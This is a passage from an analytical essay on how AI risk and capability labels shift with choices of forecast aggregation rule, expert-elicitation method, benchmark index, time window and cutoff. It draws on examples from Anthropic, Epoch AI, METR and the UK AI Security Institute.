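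The mean isn't always the highest. Suppose the regulator instead asks five specialists whether a safeguard will hold, and approves it if the panel's combined estimate is at least 90%. They answer 60%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The safeguard fails with the mean, which is 88.4%, but passes with the median (95%) or the geometric mean of odds (94.3%). When all the experts lean the same way, the mean stays closer to 50% than the geometric mean of odds does. The mean was the more cautious rule in both examples, so a regulator might prefer it even if another rule forecast slightly better.

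A panel can also give some members more weight than others. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes a hypothetical meteorologist who consults several weather models before advising Florida's governor on whether to evacuate Miami, and who weights each model by how much it deserves trust. In the cyberattack example, each expert has a weight of 20%. If the person who said 40% had a weight of 10% and the others shared the rest equally, the weighted mean would be about 8%, and the duty would not apply to the company.

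A meteorologist combining hurricane models can weight each one by how well it predicted past hurricanes. Nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes. Organisers could test experts on questions whose answers are already known, or look at their record on short-term forecasts, but skill at either may not carry over to forecasting rare events years away.

### Which rule forecasts best

The strongest evidence comes from forecasting tournaments and favours "extremizing", which means averaging the logarithms of the odds, as the geometric mean does, and then multiplying the average by a number above 1 to push the result away from 50%. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), two 2014 studies, one by Baron and colleagues and one by Satopää and colleagues, found that forecasts scored better after extremizing.

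A combined forecast can be more confident than any of the individual forecasts because different people know different things. Suppose two analysts each start from even odds and arrive at 70%. If they relied on the same report, the combined answer should be 70%. If each had separate evidence, someone who had seen both sets should be more confident than either analyst. Multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

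Extremizing would take the five cyberattack forecasts further below the line. With a multiplier of 1.5, the panel's 5.7% becomes 1.5%.

That would be a mistake if the experts started from a low base rate instead of even odds. Suppose major attacks of this kind normally have a 1% chance in any year, and five experts with separate evidence all say 2%. Each expert's evidence raised the estimate, so the combined figure should if anything exceed 2%. Extremizing with the same multiplier gives 0.3%, because the formula pushes every probability below 50% towards zero. Avoiding this would require measuring each forecast's distance from the base rate, which nobody knows for AI disasters.

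A more elaborate rule is worth using only if it outperforms the plain mean, which has no settings to choose. Researchers have long studied whether any rule does. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of such methods, cites a 1999 study of what information people need to outperform the simple average, and another paper whose title is a question about whether anything can beat it. For AI risk, too few forecasts have resolved to answer the question. Until more do, organisers could publish each expert's answer anonymously, so that readers can check whether another rule would change the label.

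### Letting experts change their minds

How experts form their judgements can matter more than the rule used to combine them. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the group's answers and reasons, let each person revise, and repeat this for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the others.

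IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert looks into the question and gives a private estimate, usually a range, a best guess and a degree of confidence. The experts then see one another's anonymous estimates and discuss why they differ, to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. They don't have to agree. They then give a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these with a formula. SaferAI's nine cybersecurity specialists worked in much the same way. Anterola and colleagues suggest replacing the numbers they assumed in their own calculation of cyber harm with IDEA estimates.

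In the cyberattack example, discussion could change the answers enough that the mean and the median give the same label. The person who said 40% might learn that the others were counting only successful attacks, and revise the answer to 8%. The mean would then fall to 5.2% and the median would stay at 5%, both below the line. If this person persuaded the others instead, and the new answers were 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the mean would be 23% and the median 20%, both above the line.

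Experts can agree after a discussion and still be wrong. Those who have read the same arguments may share the same mistake, and the narrow range of their final answers then makes the panel look more certain than it should.

### The 272-expert study

The largest recent exercise of this kind is a three-round Delphi study that Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran in late 2025 and published as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided their probability among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

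They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep doing what they do now. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The study reports the mean of the experts' probabilities. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
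|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five did, including environmental harm and inequality, and every risk stayed at 5% or more.

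The count of 18 risks depends heavily on the 10% threshold and on how the experts' answers were averaged. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a "descriptive reference level" and warn that small changes to the severity definitions could move individual risks across it. They also write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, which gives the threshold more weight than a reference level normally has. If a few experts gave very high probabilities, as in the example with the five forecasts, the medians would be lower than the means and fewer risks would reach 10%. The data are public, so anyone can recount the risks with a different threshold or averaging method.

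The intervals in the table show how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. A large panel can produce a narrow interval even when its members disagree widely.

Other results show the disagreement more clearly. Each expert picked the three risks that worried them most, and no more than 26.8% picked the same risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk on a five-point scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus if 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median. The experts reached a consensus 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable". When it was "moderately vulnerable", they reached one 14% of the time, even though any rating from 2 to 4 counted as agreement.

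The experts may also have been picturing different catastrophes. An economist could reach the top severity level by thinking of $100 billion in losses, and a biologist by thinking of a million deaths. "Pragmatic mitigations" was deliberately vague too, so each expert could imagine a different set of policies. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Most of the gap between those estimates and the study's may come from the definition, and a phrase like "10% chance of catastrophe" means little without one. California's SB 53 uses the same word for a single incident that causes $1 billion in losses, a hundredth of the study's figure.

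The experts didn't estimate the chance that at least one of the 18 risks at 10% or more would happen. Their estimates don't imply that a catastrophe is almost certain, because the risks overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

### Why a plain average of test scores moves

Combining benchmark scores raises a different problem, because the set of tests keeps changing. Suppose a model scores 95, 60 and 31 on three tests. The average is 62, which would be "Medium" under the invented government office's cutoffs of 50 and 75. The office then drops the first test because it is saturated. The average falls to 45.5, and the same model becomes "Low". If the office then adds a harder test on which the model scores 8, the average falls to 33.

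Keeping the old test doesn't solve the problem. If its score is stuck at about 95, a model that improves by 15 points on each of the other two tests raises its average by only 10. As more tests saturate, the average rises more slowly, even if models are improving as fast as before.

### Item response theory

Exam boards have a similar difficulty when they compare pupils who sat different papers. Many of them use item response theory, which estimates how able each person is and how hard each question is at the same time, on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues, from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied a version of it to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Their formula is

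score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, near 0% when its capability is far below the difficulty, and near 100% when it is far above. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability.

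Suppose the three tests in the example have slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0, 2.54 and 3.74. A model with a capability of 2.94 would score 95%, 60% and 31%. The office can calculate the 2.94 from any one of these scores, so it can drop the saturated test without changing its estimate of the model's capability.

Real test results don't agree so neatly, and nobody knows the difficulties in advance. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had scores for 1,324 pairs of model and benchmark, less than a fifth of those possible, because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

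The formula also shows why a saturated test provides little information. In the example, a rise from 60% to 61% on the middle test implies a capability gain of 0.04, while a rise from 95% to 96% on the easy test implies a gain of 0.23. A couple of wrong entries in the easy test's answer key could therefore make two models look substantially different.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score, so somebody has to choose a reference point. Ho and colleagues gave an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

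### Epoch's index and Anthropic's

Epoch AI regularly updates a version of this work, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses larger, more readable numbers. It gives GPT-4 a score of 126.19, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.71 (interval 158.95 to 164.88) and Claude Fable 5 162.48 (interval 159.33 to 165.76). The two intervals overlap, so we can't tell from the index which of those two models is better.

Anthropic built its own version from about 300 models, most of them in Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fixes the score of the June 2024 Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that these scores are not comparable with Epoch's, although the numbers look similar.

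Anthropic tests how much a score depends on the choice of benchmarks by repeating the whole calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

| Model | Score on Anthropic's index | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 |
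| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 | 46 |

The models' estimates differ by less than one point, while the intervals are 8 to 11 points wide. The interval for Mythos 5.1 extends 7 points above the estimate and less than 4 below, which suggests that some combinations of tests make the model look considerably stronger.

Mowshowitz thinks, from experience, that the scores contain much less error than the official ranges imply. But the ranges may instead be too narrow, because any two random selections of 80% of the benchmarks share most of them and so tend to give similar results. Doing the same with a plain average and reporting the raw spread would give an interval only about half as wide as a standard 95% interval. That interval would also reflect only the benchmarks Anthropic has, so it couldn't show what would happen with tests of abilities that nobody measures.

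Anthropic made further checks when it introduced the index in April 2026. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reports removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and recalculating the index at each past release date with only the data available at the time. It judged its main result, an upward bend in the trend, to be fairly stable, although the size of the bend varied a lot between versions. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could emphasise or hide the model's strengths. The index includes the tests Anthropic regularly tracks, which tend to measure whatever the company cares about most.

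Ho and colleagues made similar checks on the original method. They had excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and changing that limit made little difference. They also compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

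The index predicted scores less accurately where companies specialise. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If Epoch added several programming benchmarks, Claude would probably rise on the index relative to Gemini, although the models themselves were the same.

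The choice of benchmarks has already affected a threshold result. In November, recalculations that included different benchmarks fell on both sides of Anthropic's research threshold.

An index also changes after publication. Anthropic recalculates every score whenever it adds new models or tests, and it says the resulting shifts are well within its error bars. A shift could still move a model across a fixed cutoff of, say, 162. A regulator who wanted a fixed cutoff would therefore have to freeze a version of the index or state the cutoff relative to a named model.

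### When the tests run out

Item response theory can work around one saturated test if there are harder ones, but there are few at the top of the scale. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's estimated ability had a wide interval.

Saturation can hide a real difference between models. Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked more alike than they were because many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to their maximum scores. Newer tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. One of these tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. In Anthropic's tests for the Opus 5 system card, Claude Opus 4.8 built two complete attacks and Mythos 5 built 132. By November, Mowshowitz considered ExploitBench essentially saturated as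 well.

Outdated benchmark scores can mislead people who set thresholds. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from a general description. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues called it unsaturated at about 20%. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview scored 83%, with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, and that the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. The 20% figure probably comes from earlier models. In July, Anthropic stopped using CyberGym because it considered the benchmark saturated. If a regulator had relied on the 20% figure and set a cutoff at 50%, several models would already have scored above it.

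Scores on the same benchmark can also differ because testers run it differently. Anterola and colleagues give a top Cybench score of 93%. Anthropic reported 100% for Mythos Preview, but it used 35 of the 40 challenges because of technical constraints and gave the model ten tries at each. Anthropic had also found that its earlier marking counted some correct solutions as failures. Differences of this size don't matter much in the middle of the scale, but near the top the S-curve turns them into large differences in capability.

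### Are index points equal units?

A harder objection is that a point on the index may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Ratios between scores are certainly meaningless. Claude Fable 5's score on Epoch's index is about 29% higher than GPT-4's, but this doesn't measure how much more capable it is, because Epoch chose where to put zero. The same problem applies to the original paper's scale, on which GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's.

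Differences between models' capability estimates are less arbitrary because they don't depend on where the scale's zero is set, but they do depend on the S-curve. The formula assumes that going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%, and that this holds for every benchmark after adjusting for its slope. Nobody has shown that either assumption is true of real ability. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but give different distances between the models.

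Even if the formula is right, equal gains on the index produce unequal changes in test scores. Mowshowitz gives a rule of thumb, drawn from METR's October assessment and the discussion around it, that a gain of five points roughly doubles the chance of success at a given task. That can't be true of a task the model already completes 60% of the time. In the formula, a gain on the index multiplies the odds of success. If five points double the odds, a model goes from 10% to 18% on a hard task, from 60% to 75% on a moderate one, and from 95% to 97% on an easy one.

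Ho and colleagues accept that a single number oversimplifies, but defend it as the simplest approach that might work. Their comparison with time horizons is the best evidence that distances on their scale are meaningful, because METR measured task length separately. A gain of 0.55 on the scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, corresponds to handling tasks that take people about 7.6 times as long. But both measures rely heavily on software and reasoning tasks, so they could share the same distortion. The comparison also doesn't settle which scale to use, because if task length is the right measure of ability, equal steps on the index represent increasingly large gains.

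Much of this is harmless for a simple cutoff. A rule that applies to every model above 160 depends only on the order of the models, so any scale that keeps the order gives the same labels once someone has converted the cutoff. Rules about the speed of progress are more sensitive to the choice of scale. Suppose three models, released six months apart, score 150, 155 and 160. Progress is steady on the index but accelerating when measured by the length of the tasks the models can do. On a test where the first model scored 80%, the next two would score about 89% and 94%, and progress would appear to be slowing.

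## Does the label depend on the time window?

To tell whether progress has sped up, someone who accepts Anthropic's capability index as a fair scale still has to decide which months count as "recent" and which as "before". In April 2026, that choice determined whether Anthropic's rate of progress appeared to have doubled, the speedup named in its threshold for AI research.

### One model, two ratios

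Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and the new model scored far higher on the index. To find out whether progress had sped up, Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new company record, then fitted one straight line to the earlier models' scores over time and another to the later models' scores. The breakpoint is the date where the first line ends and the second begins. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so it is 1 if the pace stayed the same and 2 if it doubled.

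Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the slope ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Forecasting AI Futures blog post about the release, gives the slopes for the lowest and highest ratios. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025, progress rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later line, which covers 134 days with the Opus 4.5 breakpoint and 61 with the Opus 4.6 breakpoint.

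Anterola and colleagues propose a much higher threshold for all developers, which a company would cross if progress ran at five times the trend for at least three months. By their measure, Mythos Preview has a ratio of 2.66 over the 134 days and 3.29 over the 61 days.

| Who measured | Window | Slope ratio | Line at 2 | Line at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 134 days | 1.86 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
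| Anthropic | 61 days | 4.3 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Anterola and colleagues | 134 days | 2.66 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Anterola and colleagues | 61 days | 3.29 | Crossed | Not crossed |

With a threshold of 5, the label is the same in every row, and 61 days would be too short to count anyway. With a threshold of 2, the label changes with the window in Anthropic's figures, and over the 134 days it also changes with the method. The table covers only speed, not what caused the acceleration.

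Anthropic has described its threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, which suggests measuring progress over a year. But only two months had passed since Opus 4.6, and a company that always waited a year before deciding could learn of a dangerous acceleration too late.

### Why a short window gives a large ratio

Suppose progress normally runs at s points a year, and one model then scores J points above where the trend would have put it. Over a window of w years that ends with that model, the ordinary gain is s × w and the actual gain is s × w + J. Dividing the second by the first gives

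slope ratio = 1 + J / (s × w)

The jump J doesn't depend on the window, but a short window contains little ordinary progress to divide it by. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, so a jump of 6 points is realistic. With a trend of 15 points a year, the ratios are:

| Window | Ordinary gain | Gain with the jump | Slope ratio | Line at 2 | Line at 5 |
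|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 | 7.25 | 5.8 | Crossed | Crossed |
| 2 months | 2.5 | 8.5 | 3.4 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 3 months | 3.75 | 9.75 | 2.6 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 13.5 | 1.8 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 12 months | 15 | 21 | 1.4 | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The ratio falls below 5 once the window is longer than 36 days, and below 2 once it is longer than J / s, which here is 4.8 months.

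The formula gives ratios of 2.1 for the longer of Anthropic's two windows and 3.4 for the shorter, compared with Anthropic's published 1.86 and 4.3. It assumes that every other model sits exactly on the trend, but real scores scatter around it. The formula still explains why the shorter window gives a much larger ratio.

The five-times rule is also demanding. To reach a ratio of 5 over three months, a single jump would have to be 15 points, which is a year of ordinary progress. If the pace doubled permanently, the ratio would stay at 2 and never meet the rule.

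Measurement error also has a larger effect in short windows. Anthropic's interval for Mythos Preview was more than six points wide. If the model's true score were 2 points lower, the later slope over a 61-day window would fall by about 12 points a year, lowering the ratio by roughly 0.8. Over a full year, the same error would lower the ratio by only 0.13.

Analysts can also choose which date to use for a model. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Using that date puts the jump 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, and the formula gives a ratio of 8.7, above even the line at 5. A fair comparison would also date Opus 4.6 from the day Anthropic's staff first used it, but outsiders usually don't know those dates. A minimum window, like the three months that Anterola and colleagues propose, removes most of this problem.

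Jumps can also add up to a trend. If Anthropic made one 6-point jump every year on top of its ordinary progress, its average pace would be 1.4 times the old one. If it made one every 4.8 months, its average pace would double, and it would take very precise scores to tell the jumps from a steeper line.

### What the next models showed

On the day of a release, a one-off jump looks the same as the start of a faster trend, but the two have very different consequences. Forecasting AI Futures calculated that if the pace had roughly tripled, the length of task that the best models can complete would double every month instead of every three, and by the end of 2026 they would be handling tasks that take a person more than five years. The blogger thought this unlikely and guessed that Mythos Preview was an outlier.

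Scores from later models can distinguish the two explanations. If there was a one-off jump of 6 points, new models should stay about 6 points above the old line. If the slope has doubled, the gap should widen by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month.

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about one point above the old trend line. Opus 4.8 was also on that line. Neither affected the slope ratio, because the calculation uses only models that set a record and neither beat Mythos Preview. They are also weak evidence about the jump, since Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a larger class of models than Opus.

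Anthropic's reading of the trend changed over the following months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The trend has bent upwards, and nobody knows if that will continue |
| June | Mythos 5 | The old slope continues, shifted up by the jump |
| July | Opus 5 | No further change of slope, but the picture is "not conclusive" |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | The jump was a one-time event |
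| November | Mythos 5.2 | The slope has changed |

The June reading was based on two scores, 158.91 for Mythos Preview and 161.29 for Mythos 5, a gain of 2.4 points in about two months. At the old slope, the gain over that period would have been 2.5 points, and at double the slope it would have been 5. Anthropic argued that if each model were speeding up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have been further from the old trend line than Mythos Preview was, but it wasn't.

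The gain fits the one-off jump very well. But a doubled slope would have put Mythos 5 at about 163.9, which is within Anthropic's interval of 157.3 to 165.4. With scores this imprecise, two months was too short a period to rule out a doubling.

Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old line. Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation too, reasoning that its score of 162.1, though nominally the highest yet, was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's.

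By September, Anthropic had recalculated the index, lowering Mythos 5 from 161.3 to 159.46 and Opus 5 from 162.1 to 160.73. Both changes were larger than the gap between the two models. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, a gain of 2.5 points over Mythos 5 on the recalculated index. Comparing it with the July score for Mythos 5 would show a gain of only 0.7 points. Even 2.5 points in about three months is below the old slope, so the September evidence favoured a one-off jump more strongly than the June evidence had.

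In November, Anthropic reversed its reading, writing in the Mythos 5.2 system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the trend was "better modeled by a change of slope than the one-time jump". Mowshowitz's comparison of the models implies that Mythos 5.2 gained nearly five points on Mythos 5.1 in ten weeks. At the old slope, it would have gained fewer than three.

### Released and unreleased models

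METR's investigation inside Anthropic, published four days before Mythos 5.2 came out, explains part of the reversal. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR had scores for unreleased Anthropic models, three of which finished training between July and October.

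Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included the unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single step at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise, but that the internal models make this argument untenable.

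An outsider's window therefore ends earlier than the company's. Data that stop at the latest public release can be months out of date, which matters most when judging whether the pace has just changed.

METR's result is more informative than the April ratios because it covers a longer window, about a year. Over a year, the April jump alone would give a ratio of 1.4. To reach 1.9 with an old pace of 15 points a year, Anthropic would have needed about 13.5 extra points, more than twice the size of that jump. So either the slope changed or Anthropic made several jumps close together.

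METR judged that the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a wider range than the statistical interval. Thomas reports in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate also varied with the method. METR also noted that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. These ranges all include 2, so the label remained unsettled even with a year of data and access to unreleased models.

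### Letting the data choose the breakpoint

Anthropic placed its breakpoints next to the model that looked unusual. A stricter method is to search the whole period for the date at which a bend fits best. Epoch AI did this, starting with 149 models from many developers, released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new record on its public index, tried 5,000 possible dates and chose the one that gave the smallest errors.

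The best date for the change was 8 April 2024. Progress ran at 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI then repeated the search on 2,000 random resamplings of the data. With the most extreme 5% of results at each end left out, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 and the date from March 2023 to August 2024. Four years of data were enough to show that progress had probably sped up, but not to date the change to within a year.

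Epoch AI also excluded dates near either end of the record, so the last few months could not form a window by themselves. That rule would have prevented a ratio like Anthropic's 4.3, but it also delays detection of any recent change.

The search assumed that progress follows straight lines. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers dropped that assumption and compared eight shapes:

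- one straight line for the whole period;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models;
- a line that bends only if the data justify it;
- five curves that steepen over time, the most extreme of which reaches infinity at a definite date.

The researchers judged each curve shape by how well it predicted later scores. They fitted the curve to the scores of models released up to some date, predicted the scores that followed, then added the next model and repeated the process. They chose the prediction error over the following six months as the main measure before they looked at the results. They also tried four ways of selecting the data, some of which prevent frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

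The comparison covered Epoch's index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from a coding test called WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration, and across them, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher than non-reasoning models and then improved two to three times as fast, so a one-off jump and a change of slope happened together. Anthropic's two explanations for Mythos Preview could therefore both be true.

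The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Its models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. The record before reasoning models is also only about a year long, so any acceleration would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the three indices that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and training works best.

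A useful rule from the comparison is to choose the window whose trend line best predicts the next models. This rule could not have settled the question about Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the next models did not exist yet, but by November there were enough of them to change Anthropic's mind.

### The earlier window matters too

A slope ratio also depends on which period counts as normal. Anthropic's "before" slope in April was about 15.5 points a year, roughly the same as the fast slope Epoch AI found after April 2024. So the pace treated as normal when Mythos Preview appeared was probably already the result of one acceleration. Measured against the slower years before 2024, Anthropic's later slope of 28.8 would be about 3.5 times normal instead of 1.86. The 3.5 figure is rough because the two indices use different benchmarks.

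METR raised the opposite worry about its own estimate, that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used as a baseline. If so, the 1.9 partly reflects a return to a faster historical pace.

Anthropic's policy partly protects against a slow baseline, because one of its two comparisons is with the fastest pace the company has sustained without much help from AI. A company therefore can't make an ordinary year look dramatic by comparing it with a poor one. But as AI helps with more of the research, the last generations built without much help will be further in the past, and the baseline will depend on older and sparser test results.

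### Measuring the total change instead of the rate

Political scientists face the same choice when they label countries. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg asks several thousand experts to rate countries' institutions. It combines their ratings using an item response model, which is related to the method behind the capability indices and allows for some raters being stricter or less reliable than others. One result is an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1.

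V-Dem researchers have used two kinds of time window to decide which countries are becoming less democratic. One compares a country's latest score with its score ten years earlier. The other has no fixed length. It starts when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and the decline counts if it reaches 0.10 in total before the country recovers or stays level for several years.

Suppose a country's score falls from 0.70 to 0.58 in one year and then stays there. Under the ten-year comparison, the country keeps the label "declining" for ten years and then loses it, although its score has not improved. The second rule assigns the decline to the year it happened.

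A second invented country loses 0.012 every year. After five years it has lost 0.06, so researchers don't label it under the 0.10 rule. In the ninth year the total reaches 0.108, and they label all nine years in hindsight. The labels for the most recent years may always still change, as Anthropic's reading of Mythos Preview did.

A total doesn't grow when the time window shrinks, because it isn't converted into a yearly rate. Anthropic could report Mythos Preview's lead as a total too. The old trend line rose by 13.6 points a year, so a model 5.8 points above it was about five months ahead of schedule, whether the breakpoint was at Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. However, a five-month lead could have built up in one release or over several years, and a threshold meant to catch runaway progress has to distinguish those cases.

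### Did AI cause the change?

Anthropic uses the overall trend mainly to rule out a large speedup from AI, since AI can't have sped up progress much if progress as a whole has not sped up. If progress has sped up, the company still has to find out why. This reasoning also depends on the window. Had the pace doubled two months ago, a slope measured over the past twelve months would be only about 1.2 times the earlier pace, and the company could wrongly conclude that progress had not sped up.

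In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace, one of which concerned timing. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from the weaker models that existed while Anthropic was building it. Any help from Mythos Preview itself would show only in its successors. A ratio measured on a model's release day therefore reflects the help that earlier models gave.

The third reason was that overall progress does not speed up as much as individual work does, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

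Forecasting AI Futures reports an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the same fourfold productivity uplift would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply that fourfold productivity would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Under the same assumption, Greenblatt's estimate implies that doubling the speed of progress would take about 5.6 times the productivity, compared with Anthropic's 40.

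The gap matters more as the reported uplift grows. By October, employees with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. On the same assumption, that would mean 1.6 times the progress by Anthropic's figures and 2.7 times by Greenblatt's. METR considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence, because they came from quick answers to informal polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

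Fourth, Anthropic followed up on several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

The acceleration in 2024 supports Anthropic's caution. The slope increased by a factor of 1.85, and Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. The AI systems of early 2024 were probably too weak to have caused it. One good idea about training can apparently change the slope by almost as much as Anthropic's threshold requires.

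By November the evidence about what caused the speed-up had changed. METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by expanding its training compute faster than before. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but this estimate was very uncertain, and people still directed the research.

The label depends on whether the whole increase counts or only AI's share. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That falls short of the sustained "AI-attributable" doubling that Anthropic's system cards use as the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires only a dramatic acceleration that probably has to do with automated research, and under that wording the whole 1.9 counts. At the same 80% share, AI alone would have doubled the pace if the overall ratio were 2.25, which is well inside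 METR's interval.

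## Does the label depend on the cutoff?

Moving a cutoff slightly doesn't change the label of a model that is far from it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran three OpenAI models through its hardest simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the Astra counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. Even allowing for luck in so few runs, the three labels would be the same whether a regulator set the cutoff at one success or at a 70% success rate.

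Models close to a cutoff are harder to label because results vary from one attempt to the next. Developers also tend to improve their models in small steps, so a model will eventually fall close to almost any cutoff.

### A line at the first success

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum line for cyber based on The Last Ones, an older AISI simulation with 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model crosses the line when its rate of full completion is "distinguishable from zero" within a fixed computing budget.

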